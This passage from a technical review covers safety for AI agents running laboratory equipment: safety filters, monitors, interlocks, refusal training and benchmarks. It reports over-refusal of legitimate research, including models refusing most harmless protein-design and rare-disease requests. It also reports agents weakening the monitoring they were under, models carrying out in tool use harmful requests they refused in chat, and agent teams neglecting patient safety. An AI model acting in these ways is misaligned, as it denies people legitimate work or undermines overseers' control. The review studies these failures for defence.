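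VERID's simulator, much like AutoDNA's, tracks volumes, tips, positions and time, none of which would reveal that a reaction was about to overheat. *Safe-SDL* recommends simple models for familiar operations and detailed simulations of heat, flow and reaction rates for new materials or possible runaway reactions. In its example, an agent requests injecting a catalyst all at once. The digital twin predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the agent proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a real intervention but leaves empirical deployment results to a later version.

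Such a prediction depends on reaction rates, which may not have been measured for a new compound. If the software has to guess them, it should escalate to a chemist. Once the run starts, it should compare predicted and measured temperatures. A growing difference means either the model is wrong or a sensor is failing, and either is a good reason to pause further additions.

### Operating limits as mathematics

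*Safe-SDL* expresses operating limits as a set of permitted states. Let x stand for the state of the laboratory at one moment, including its temperatures, pressures and the positions of its equipment. The permitted states are

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}.

Each function cᵢ represents one constraint. For a reactor that must not exceed 80 °C, the constraint could be c₁(x) = T − 80, where T is the temperature. At 70 °C its value is −10, which satisfies the limit, and at 85 °C its value is 5, which breaks it. All constraints must hold at once, so a low pressure can't compensate for a high temperature.

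A reactor can be inside its limits and about to leave them. At 79 °C and heating by 5 °C per minute, it has 12 seconds left. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the reactor, h = 80 − T. The controller has to keep

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

which means that the margin h may shrink only slowly, and more slowly as it gets smaller. The constant γ sets how quickly the reactor may approach the limit. If the equipment always has some available action that meets this condition, h is a control barrier function.

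When the agent requests a control u_AI, such as a heating rate, a filter calculates

u* = argmin ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh.

A safety filter passes the agent's request through unchanged if it would keep the system inside the safe set. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest available control that would keep the system there.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that u is the rate at which the temperature rises and γ is 0.1 per minute. The margin then shrinks at rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ γ(80 − T). At 70 °C, the highest permitted rate is 0.1 × 10 = 1 °C per minute. If the agent requests 5 °C per minute, the filter reduces it to 1 °C per minute.

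| Temperature | Highest permitted rate | Result of requesting 5 °C per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 5 °C per minute | Unchanged |
| 70 °C | 1 °C per minute | Cut to 1 |
| 79 °C | 0.1 °C per minute | Cut to 0.1 |
| 80 °C | 0 | No further heating |
| 82 °C | −0.2 °C per minute | Cooling |

At the requested rate, the reactor would go from 70 to 80 °C in two minutes. With the filter, it takes about 23 minutes to reach 79 °C and never exceeds 80 °C. A larger γ allows faster heating. At γ = 0.5 per minute, the filter would allow the full requested rate of 5 °C per minute at 70 °C.

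The filter makes the smallest change it can, but that change may still affect the experiment, because slower heating can give a different product. The laboratory should record the heating rate it actually used, or the search algorithm will attribute the result to conditions that never occurred. If the correction is large, the protocol should also go back to the person who approved it.

### What the guarantee assumes

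The guarantee holds only if the model describes the reactor correctly. The example assumes that only the controller changes the temperature. Suppose the reaction adds 3 °C per minute and the model leaves this out. At 70 °C the filter still permits a rise of 1 °C per minute, so the temperature actually rises at 4 °C per minute, and the reactor passes 80 °C in about three minutes.

With the reaction's heat in the model, the condition would be u ≤ γ(80 − T) − 3. At 70 °C the upper limit on u is −2, so the controller would have to cool the reactor by at least 2 °C per minute. If the cooling system can't do that, no available control satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer applies.

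The filter also relies on its sensors. If the probe reads five degrees low, the reactor can reach 85 °C while the software records 80. Delays cause the same kind of error. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that the mathematics assumes continuous observation and control, while laboratories send commands and take readings at intervals. If the controller in the example updated only every 15 minutes, it would hold the rate at 1 °C per minute for the whole interval and take the reactor from 70 to 85 °C. The margin below the real danger point therefore has to cover sensor error and delay as well as the heater's overshoot.

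Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Safe-SDL*, propose a monitor that would track temperature, contact force and the robot's distance from glassware for the whole run, including long waits, when a reaction may still be releasing heat. The monitor divides each reading's distance from its limit by a fixed scale, so that degrees and millimetres are comparable, and uses the smallest result as its safety margin. If that margin gets too small, or a reading is missing or out of date, the monitor blocks new actions and starts a safe response.

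The monitor could miss a violation between two readings, so Zhang and colleagues want laboratories to measure delays and sampling intervals on their own equipment. It would also miss any hazard not written into its formula. The team would use separate controls and human approval for chemical, pressure and biological hazards that the formula omits.

### Interlocks and emergency stops

An interlock has to work even when the software's model or data are wrong. On the reactor, it could cut the heater's power at 85 °C, using its own temperature probe. If it shared the drifting probe with the filter, both would fail together. Relief valves and rupture disks need no electronics, so they open when the pressure gets too high even if the whole control system has failed. Automatic protection is essential for very fast processes, such as a heating method described in *Safe-SDL* that can pass 3,000 kelvin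 within milliseconds.

Shared parts can undo much of the benefit of several checks. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangerous commands. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same command only once in 1,000. But if a faulty shared probe causes all three to fail in 1% of cases, they all miss at least one in 100.

An emergency stop lets a person act on something the sensors don't cover, such as smoke or an unusual smell. It should act directly on the equipment, not send the agent a message asking it to stop. QuEra Computing, a quantum computer company, gave Claude control of a laser system through Anthropic's interface. The company reports that the declared limits, interlocks and emergency stops work at the hardware interface, independently of the model.

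### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting all the power can make some experiments more dangerous. Suppose a pump is slowly adding a reagent to a reaction that gives off heat. The safe response to a fault is usually to stop the pump and keep the stirrer and cooling running. If everything stops, the reagent already in the vessel keeps reacting without cooling.

If the stirrer fails while the pump keeps running, unreacted reagent can build up in a layer, and restarting the stirrer may mix it all in at once and release the heat in a burst. An interlock should stop the pump whenever the stirrer stops, and nobody should restart either until a chemist has assessed what is in the vessel. The emergency stop also needs to be designed specifically for this reactor, with backup power for the cooling.

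Biologists may need a controlled stop to save a sample. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a qPCR machine, which copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling, and asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher agrees, the system ends the cycles and holds the sample at 4 °C.

Zhang and colleagues propose that each device declare which of its actions can be undone. A heater can return to a safe temperature, but a robot can't recover a reagent that has already reacted. Their software could require higher approval for irreversible steps or prohibit retrying them automatically. If one of those steps failed, the software would try to reach a safe state, since it couldn't restore the earlier one.

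Even a harmless-looking retry can make a fault worse. At Genentech, bubbles in a protein solution caused an error while Claude was running a routine assay. Claude retried the same well with different settings, which produced more bubbles. Anthropic reports that the researchers had to explain that the fault was physical, not a software bug. The remedy was to move to a clean well and mix less.

### What instrument standards express

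Many of these checks depend on the description an instrument provides to software. SiLA 2, an open standard for connecting laboratory instruments, supplies most of what a format check needs. It lets software find an instrument on the network, list its commands and the type of input each one takes, read live values, and follow the progress of a long operation.

A SiLA 2 description can attach a unit and a numerical range to an input, so software can reject a temperature that the heater doesn't support. The standard also has a feature for locking an instrument, which SiLA_python's code example *WIP* (2021) demonstrates. *LAP*, a rival design from June 2026, therefore somewhat overstates its case when it argues that SiLA 2 cannot express physical safety limits or hazard classes for each function, or reserve an instrument for one user. But a numerical range doesn't indicate whether exceeding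 it would spoil a measurement or start a fire, and *LAP* is right that this matters to an agent choosing its own commands.

Under *LAP*, each instrument would publish a signed description that lists its physical limits and states, for each function, which of four safety classes it belongs to and whether it is reversible. An operator's approval of a hazardous action would apply to one task with exact settings. Nobody had implemented the specification when it was published.

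Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard in August 2026. Users describe a device in ordinary language, and the software produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that a common driver can't work out accurate limits or guarantee that the descriptions are complete. If the user forgets to mention a seal that softens at 90 °C, the file will leave it out.

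Even a complete description of the instrument can't cover every hazard, because the manufacturer can't know which solvent the laboratory will use. The solvent's temperature limit has to come from the hazard screen and the approved protocol. Engineers can enforce that limit in PUDA, for example, by wrapping a SiLA 2 instrument in a reviewed driver and adding their own range checks to the driver.

### What developers have built and tested

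The published systems are at very different stages.

| System | Built or tested | Proposed or untested |
|---|---|---|
| PUDA | Reviewed drivers and command checks, in use in several laboratories | A simulator for rehearsing protocols |
| VERID | Digital twin, rehearsal and a second check before the run, tested with dye and water | Biosecurity screening; work with hazardous chemicals |
| AutoLabs | Self-checks, scored against reference procedures for five experiments | Any effect on physical faults or accidents |
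| Zhang and colleagues' framework | Control engine, device adapters and a command log | The safety monitor, the model that would choose actions, and fault tests |
| *Safe-SDL* | Mathematical framework, with examples from existing systems | Deployment results for the whole framework |

PUDA has the widest practical use, but Ren and colleagues describe how laboratories operate it without reporting how many dangerous commands it stops. They say that PUDA does not certify chemical safety or guarantee that every command is safe. VERID has the most informative physical tests, partly because its developers report the errors that the digital twin missed. Those tests used dye and water, so they did not test VERID's rules against dangerous reagent combinations. Google Research's October 2026 announcement, *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, also describes a search for molecules that bind to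 cancer targets, which should be a harder test of the equipment checks.

Zhang and colleagues have planned an experiment that would fill the gap. They would deliberately cause overheating, displaced containers and communication failures. They would then measure how many hazardous actions the software blocks, how many normal ones it blocks by mistake, how often the system breaks a limit and how long it takes to reach a safe state. For comparison, they would repeat some runs with the software's safety gate off, either in simulation or on equipment whose physical interlocks stay on. Because they would know which faults they had caused, they could calculate what share the checks catch, as is done with planted errors to test human reviewers.

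## Training an agent to refuse, ask or pause

Equipment checks only matter once an agent has chosen a dangerous command. Developers also train language models not to choose one. This training could catch hazards that no sensor measures, because the model can read the whole protocol and the request behind it. But developers designed most of it for conversation, where the main choice is whether to answer, and a laboratory agent has more options than that.

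### Five possible responses

| Response | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The experiment is inside the approved limits | Repeating a reaction at a permitted temperature |
| Propose a safer version | A known hazard has a known remedy | Using a vented vessel for a reaction that gives off gas |
| Ask for missing facts | The user probably knows the answer | Whether a sample contains live virus |
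| Escalate | The decision needs more knowledge or authority | Heating a new compound with no stability data |
| Refuse | No change would make the aim acceptable | Making a chemical weapon |

An agent should refuse when it knows the aim is prohibited, because even a safer way to make a chemical weapon would help the user make one.

Uncertainty about a hazard rarely justifies refusal. The agent should ask the user for any missing fact they are likely to know, such as a vessel's pressure rating, and escalate to a chemist if nobody has measured it.

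After an unexpected result, the agent should alert a chemist and start no new experiments until the chemist has looked at the result. Suppose a mixture warms by 30 degrees when the chemist expected 5. The prediction behind the approval was wrong, and the rest of the campaign may depend on the same prediction.

### Examples, preferences and written rules

The simplest training method uses examples of good responses. Experts collect requests and write the response they want to each. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those responses more likely. This works well for teaching an agent to ask a chemist clear questions, but nobody can write an example for every experiment an agent might propose.

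Preference training needs only a judgement about which of two responses is better. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) applied it to agents that use software tools. Their method, MOSAIC, has the agent write a plan. If the step seems risky, the agent also writes a safety check covering possible harm and whether the action can be reversed. It then acts, refuses or stops to ask the user for clarification.

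During training, the agent attempts each task four times, and a second language model compares every pair of attempts. An attempt earns one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for a tie. Suppose the task is to heat a mixture in a vessel that the user hasn't described. One attempt asks about the vessel, one refuses, one starts heating and then stops, and one finishes the job without checking. If the second model prefers them in that order, they earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. After the scores are adjusted for correct formatting and excessive length, training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

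A judge that compares whole attempts can distinguish an early refusal from a late one. A score based only on the outcome might be the same for both, because neither finished the task. In a laboratory, a late refusal could leave a hot, half-reacted mixture in the vessel.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three small models this way, then tested them on unfamiliar harmful tasks and harmless versions of the same tasks.

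| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before and after | Harmless tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 87% | 13%, 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86%, 89% | 13%, 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94%, 88% | 43%, 19% |

Phi-4 refused far too much before training. Training made it more useful, but it also missed a few more harmful tasks. The two Qwen models became more cautious on both harmful and harmless tasks. The method also depends on the judge, because a judge that scores fluent chemistry above correct chemistry, as one did in the ChemCrow comparison, would train the agent to favor fluency over correctness.

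Developers can also train a model on written rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a list of principles and rewrites it. The rewritten answers become training examples. The model then uses the same principles to state preferences between pairs of answers, so a person doesn't have to judge each pair. Changing a rule is easier than collecting thousands of new judgements, although the developer still has to retrain the model.

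With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, which train a model to give as much help as its safety policy allows rather than either answering fully or refusing. A laboratory agent that proposes a safer version of an experiment does something similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same standard to both answers and actions. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

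OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes training a web-browsing agent to ask for confirmation before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an e-mail. In tests, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, and in all the tests that involved financial transactions. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because of flaws in the test. A laboratory would have to limit such a rule to a short list of hazardous actions.

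### Classifiers that watch the model

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks prohibited content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised one for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June. Staff rewrote the rules for which biology content to allow or block and asked experts to comment on them. Staff then used the rules to produce training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research.

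The classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. When it blocks a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, is supposed to answer instead. The August revision cut these fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The company plans to offer verified access for that work.

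Anthropic (2026) released the same underlying model in a second form, Mythos 5, for which it does not list those extra safeguards. Two laboratories could therefore see very different refusals from the same underlying model.

Expert questions are harder to classify than textbook ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper, reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26.05% of those in a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors at the same level of protection. A laboratory agent mostly asks specialist questions, so the graduate-level figure is probably the better estimate of how often those classifiers would have wrongly flagged its questions.

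Like other misuse screens, these classifiers offer little protection against accidents.

### Missed hazards and refused research

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on protein-design requests. They wrote three versions of each of 47 tasks. The first version targets an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. They added 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim, which any model should refuse. In May 2026, they gave each of 19 models every request five times.

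| Model | Harmful requests missed | Dual-use requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 100% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 87.7% | 57.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 81.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4.0% | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.7% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The harmful column is the clearest measure of missed hazards, because refusing a dual-use request may be a mistake. The dual-use requests had a legitimate research purpose, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin.

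Models that refused more often were no better at spotting harm. Opus 4.6 already refused every harmful request, and Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless ones as Opus 4.6 did. Grok 4.20 also refused every harmful request but only 3% of the harmless ones. Nearly all the Claude refusals had the same stated reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter rather than case-by-case reasoning. Their test covers the whole service a customer uses, so it can't separate the model's judgement from the effect of any classifier around it.

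Even a low rate of needless refusals adds up over a long job. If each of ten steps had an independent 3% chance of refusal, about 26% of jobs would have at least one refusal. If the chance were 33%, about 98% would. Real refusals cluster by subject, so some jobs would run smoothly and others would never finish. The Claude models refused 10.1% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of harmless requests to design an enzyme.

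*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 before the August revision. The model refused 17.4% of questions from a medical licensing exam and 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Of the 258 points it missed on the exam, 215 were on questions that all three comparison models answered correctly. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so these figures reflect a policy decision more than a training failure.

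In those tests, refused questions usually got a blank reply, with no sign that another model had taken over. Laboratory software should treat a blank reply as a pause and notify somebody. If it treated the reply as a connection fault, it might keep retrying while a sample spoiled. When another model does take over, the software should record which one, because a weaker model would then be planning the experiment.

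A model's refusal is a poor substitute for a hazard screen, so a laboratory still has to run its own sequence check whether or not the model refuses. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 declined to engage with 76.4% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 declined 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. *BioFirewall* treats a refusal as a policy response that correlates with hazard, not as a finding that the sequence is dangerous.

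### From conversation to laboratory actions

A model that refuses a request in conversation may carry it out when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that chat refusals poorly predicted what the models did with tools. In the worst cases, models with tools carried out up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model was selecting an action. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports a similar failure in models controlling a two-armed robot, on tasks such as putting a pressurised can on a burner.

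Chemistry agents can have this problem even when the user doesn't disguise a harmful request. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to several models, first alone and then inside five scientific agents. Each agent added its own instructions and tools but left the model unchanged. GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of the requests both alone and inside an agent called STELLA, but on 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent.

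GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in the study, did better. None of the five agents made it more likely to help with a direct harmful request. In adversarial tests, though, its compliance rose from 2% when used alone to between 8% and 30% inside the agents. Language models judged the answers, and no chemists checked whether the harmful ones were correct. Lee and colleagues also don't know which parts of the agents caused the change. They recommend repeating safety tests whenever a developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

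No developer appears to have published a refusal or escalation method trained on laboratory actions. MOSAIC's training used general software tasks, and OpenAI's confirmation training covered online actions. Anthropic's biology classifier checks requests and model outputs, not the state of a reactor. An agent may apply what it learned in those settings to a laboratory, but that has to be tested.

*Risks of AI scientists*, published by Xiangru Tang and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2025, proposes that experts mark actions and their results during real laboratory work, and that developers train agents on those records. This is difficult because scientists publish their findings but rarely record the full sequence of what they did, including when they hesitated or stopped. The paper also proposes adding simulated scenarios with ambiguous instructions and hidden hazards, and having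 the agent request expert demonstrations where its knowledge is limited. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a test of robots' safety reasoning in laboratories, likewise concludes that realistic laboratory datasets still need to be built.

Most of the dangerous examples would have to come from simulated accidents, because nobody should cause real ones to train an agent. Records of near misses would also help, particularly if they include what a chemist noticed before stopping.

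### When a review is worth its cost

Training can make an agent more or less willing to escalate, but someone must decide how willing it should be. Statisticians call the choice to hand over a doubtful case the "reject option". C. K. Chow analysed it in 1970 for pattern recognition, where, for example, a machine that reads characters might leave an unclear one to a person.

The comparison of a $50 review with a $500,000 accident in hazard screening was a simple case of this choice. Let p be the probability that an experiment causes harm, H the cost of that harm and r the cost of a review. If a reviewer would always catch the problem, the agent should escalate when the expected harm exceeds the cost of review:

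pH > r, or p > r/H.

Suppose the harm would cost $100,000 and a review costs $50. The agent should escalate when the probability of harm is above 50/100,000 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. It should therefore proceed at a probability of 0.0001, where the expected harm is $10, and escalate at 0.002, where the expected harm is $200.

Reviewers make mistakes, so each review prevents less harm and the threshold is higher. If they catch only three-quarters of dangerous experiments, it rises to about 0.00067. The experiments are still just as dangerous, so a laboratory with poor reviewers should spend money on better review or equipment protection instead of sending those reviewers more alerts.

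By the same reasoning, refusal should be rare when the only concern is an accident. Refusing a safe experiment loses its value, V, so the expected cost of refusal is (1 − p)V. If the experiment is worth $2,000 and the reviewer is reliable, refusing is cheaper than a $50 review only when p exceeds 0.975. The agent should escalate when p is between 0.0005 and 0.975.

All of this works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, so that about one in 2,000 of the experiments it gives a 0.0005 probability of harm do cause harm. Suppose an accident would cost $100,000, and the agent estimates its probability at 0.0002 when the true probability is 0.002. The agent will skip a $50 review because it calculates an expected loss of $20, when the true expected loss is $200. Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.0005,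 a laboratory would need about 6,000 comparable experiments without an accident, which it won't have for a new compound.

*Risks of AI scientists* suggests a rule that relies less on exact numbers. An expert would have to validate any action that the agent has too little data to support. This is a better default for new chemistry, although someone still has to define "too little".

Chow's rule is also a poor guide when the harm has no sensible price. If the harm is priced at $10 million, the threshold is one in 200,000, and at $10 billion it is one in 200 million. Nobody can estimate the chance of releasing a dangerous pathogen that precisely, and the answer would depend on the price chosen. The people at risk may also be neighbours who had no say in the price. For deaths and outbreaks, a laboratory should set fixed prohibitions and mandatory reviews that apply however low the agent estimates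 the risk to be.

### When several agents share the work

Some laboratories, such as AutoDNA, divide the work among several agents, and each agent could leave a safety problem for another to handle. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Aligning AI Teams*, which studied teams of Claude agents working on software and consulting tasks, not laboratory experiments.

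In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, but their budget made this impossible, so they had to choose between the two. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others one agent managed eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was about 59 points lower for the teams' programs than for those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two.

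Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it once they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A laboratory therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable or careful its model is alone.

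Srinivasan and colleagues, who tested only Claude models, found that adding a reviewer or a group chat did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole result and had authority to change any part of it.

The laboratory equivalent would be an agent that checks the complete protocol, including the hand-offs between the other agents. It should be able to stop the work, but any change it makes would still have to go through the hazard screen and the approval gate. The laboratory also needs a named person for that agent to escalate to.

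### Trained judgement or external limits

Trained judgement covers situations that nobody wrote a rule for. A model may detect that several harmless-looking steps have a harmful purpose, or that a chemist has probably confused two units. This judgement is also improving. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI treats this kind of training as the main protection against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer.

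For laboratory equipment, external limits should come first. A reactor accepts a short list of commands, and engineers can set a range for each one. A complete set of limits is hard to write for a general-purpose agent, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Risks of AI scientists* makes a similar case for giving agents a fixed, finite set of actions. External limits also stay the same when a developer updates the model, whereas trained behaviour can change considerably, as it did between the two versions of Claude Opus.

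The agent also must not be able to loosen its own limits, though it can safely be allowed to tighten them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring they were under.

Much still depends on the agent's training, because the experiments within these limits vary in risk and the equipment can't judge a user's purpose. An agent that escalates sensibly also spares the reviewer hundreds of needless alerts. Tang and colleagues propose starting an agent on well-understood, low-risk tasks and expanding its authority as it meets safety targets. The laboratory should choose those targets carefully, since a few hundred uneventful runs provide little evidence about rare accidents. It should also repeat the tests when the model changes.

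## Testing whether an agent recognises hazards and acts on them

Testing whether an agent's training works in a laboratory requires exposing the agent to hazards and observing what it does. Most published tests assess only what a model writes. In a few, the model acts in a simulation, and in fewer still it operates real equipment. A model that gives good answers may still act unsafely, so the tests closest to real work are the most informative, though they also tend to be the smallest.

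### Answers to questions

LabSafety Bench, the source of the earlier figures on chemical releases, has 765 multiple-choice questions based on OSHA rules and 3,128 open-ended questions about 404 written laboratory scenarios. For each scenario, a model has to identify the hazards or predict what a particular mistake would cause. The developers tested 19 models. Many did well on multiple choice, but none scored above 70% on identifying hazards.

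Those models are old now, but newer ones still score well below chemists. *BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,000 questions about images and videos of chemical laboratories. Sixty of these questions used photographs to test knowledge of safety and standard practice. Three chemists who had not helped to build the test averaged 95.0% on those sixty. The best model, a small one designed for robots, scored 76.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55.0% and GPT-5.5 only 28.3%, slightly below the 30.4% that random guessing would give on the test's image questions.

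Sixty questions are too few to rank the models with much confidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 86% for the best model and from 18% to 41% for GPT-5.5. Another small test, the 21 items about experiment safety in *LabOPBench* (2026), reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better on both of the test's scores, though no model exceeded 51%. A laboratory shouldn't choose its agent based on one such result.

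A safety question also indicates that there is a hazard to find, and a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers. An agent working to raise a yield gets neither hint.

### Plans for a photographed laboratory

*LABSHIELD* is closer to laboratory work because a model has to notice the hazard and plan a response. Its 164 tasks are based on photographs of a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, taken with a robot's head, torso and wrist cameras. Each task belongs to one of four safety tiers. The robot should carry out harmless tasks, verify low-risk ones, stop and alert a person to moderate risks, and refuse high-risk ones.

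The test had two forms. The first had 1,439 multiple-choice questions. The second required a model to name the unsafe factors in the scene, explain what could go wrong and write a plan. The overall safety score averages several measures of those open-ended answers, and GPT-4o judged some of them.

| | Multiple choice | Open answers | Danger underestimated when the robot should stop or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
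| People | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5 | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |

On average, models scored 32.0 percentage points lower on open answers than on multiple choice. The two forms are scored differently, so stricter marking could explain some of the drop. But people who took both forms dropped by less than five points, which suggests that most of the models' drop reflects a real weakness. Multiple-choice accuracy was also a poor predictor of caution. Of the models in the table, o3 had the highest multiple-choice score and underestimated danger most often.

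The plans often looked better than they were. The judge gave GPT-4o's plans 78.4 out of 100 for feasibility under the safety constraints, but only 32.9% of them matched what the experts would have done. The human plans scored 88.4 for feasibility, and 85.4% of them matched. Some of the models' mistakes may come from overlooking glassware. Maps of the models' attention showed that they focused on opaque objects and neglected transparent containers, which hold most of what is dangerous in a chemistry laboratory.

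GPT-5.2 had the best open-answer score, but it had helped write the tasks, which may have given it an advantage. The underestimation figures cover only dangerous tasks, so they don't measure how often a model would stop harmless work. No robot carried out any of the plans, so the results don't show whether a model that writes "stop and alert" about a photograph would abandon a half-finished job.

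### Actions in simulation

An agent that knows it should switch off a beam still has to find the control. *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of skill with browser simulations of eight scientific instruments. The agent has to complete 96 subtasks, such as loading a sample or focusing an image, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. GPT-5.5 averaged 73% across the instruments. The best agent, which put GPT-5.5 inside a framework for planning and checking its actions, reached 81%, and people reached 92%. These scores don't measure safety, but they help to interpret a safety test, because an agent that fails to stop an instrument may have missed the danger or may have clicked in the wrong place.

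*Labference* (2026) records those two failures separately. It tests whether a robot bases its next action on what actually happened, using a simulated arm, a balance and four weights of 10, 20, 50 and 100 grams. A sample is on the balance, and the robot has to add the one weight that brings the reading to a target. If the balance reads 150 grams and the target is 160, the robot should add the 10-gram weight.

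The developers trained two models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, each on 180 demonstrations. In 50 trials each, one model chose the correct weight 20% of the time and the other 18%, compared with about 25% expected from picking at random. In one failed trial, the balance read 170 grams, the target was 180 grams, and the robot placed the 100-gram weight neatly on the pan. A test that checked only whether the weight reached the pan would have counted this trial as a success.

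A system that used a GPT model to control the arm chose correctly in all ten trials and completed eight. The two failures were linked to dropped weights. Each trial needed about 30 minutes of computation for 50 seconds of movement. The simulator pauses while the model computes, but a real reaction would keep heating.

So far, *Labference* has results only for this easy weighing task, which involves no hazard, but its planned method would suit hazard tests well. The developers intend to run matched pairs of trials with the same instruction and layout but one changed fact that calls for a different action. In a chemistry version, the temperature might hold steady in one trial and climb in the other. An agent that kept adding reagent in both trials, or stopped in both, would not be using the temperature reading.

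### Capability and restraint

A safe result can mean that an agent declined to do something dangerous or that it tried and failed. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by correcting their capability scores for refusals and reporting the refusals separately. They gave eight models three biology tasks: programming a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA, designing suitable pieces, and completing a dual-use DNA design task.

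Every model outperformed the median human expert on every task. On the robot task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly in all ten runs, while the experts, who had up to five hours, averaged 20%. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every sample of the dual-use task, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused none. Claude Opus 4.6 also refused more than half the samples of the ordinary design task, even though it scored perfectly when it answered.

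A test that counts only completed harmful tasks gives both a refusal and a failed attempt a score of zero. An agent that failed might succeed after its next update, and one that refused might comply if its developer relaxed a policy. A laboratory therefore needs to record refusals and failed attempts separately to know which change to worry about.

*ABC-Bench* also includes a small physical test. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a real robot from the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot's deck. A person passed any error messages back to the model until each program ran. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts joined the DNA correctly. The success rate was higher than in simulation, apparently because the model didn't always use the simulator to check its work. A simulated test can therefore underestimate what an agent will manage on real equipment. It can also miss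 faults that the simulator doesn't model.

### Actions on a real microscope

The best evidence that agents depart from instructions on real equipment comes from tests on an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. A careless movement can break the tip or scratch the sample. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), Mandal, Soni and colleagues connected an agent to one of these microscopes and wrote 100 tasks for it, from looking up a setting to taking and analysing an image. A journal version, *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, followed in October 2025.

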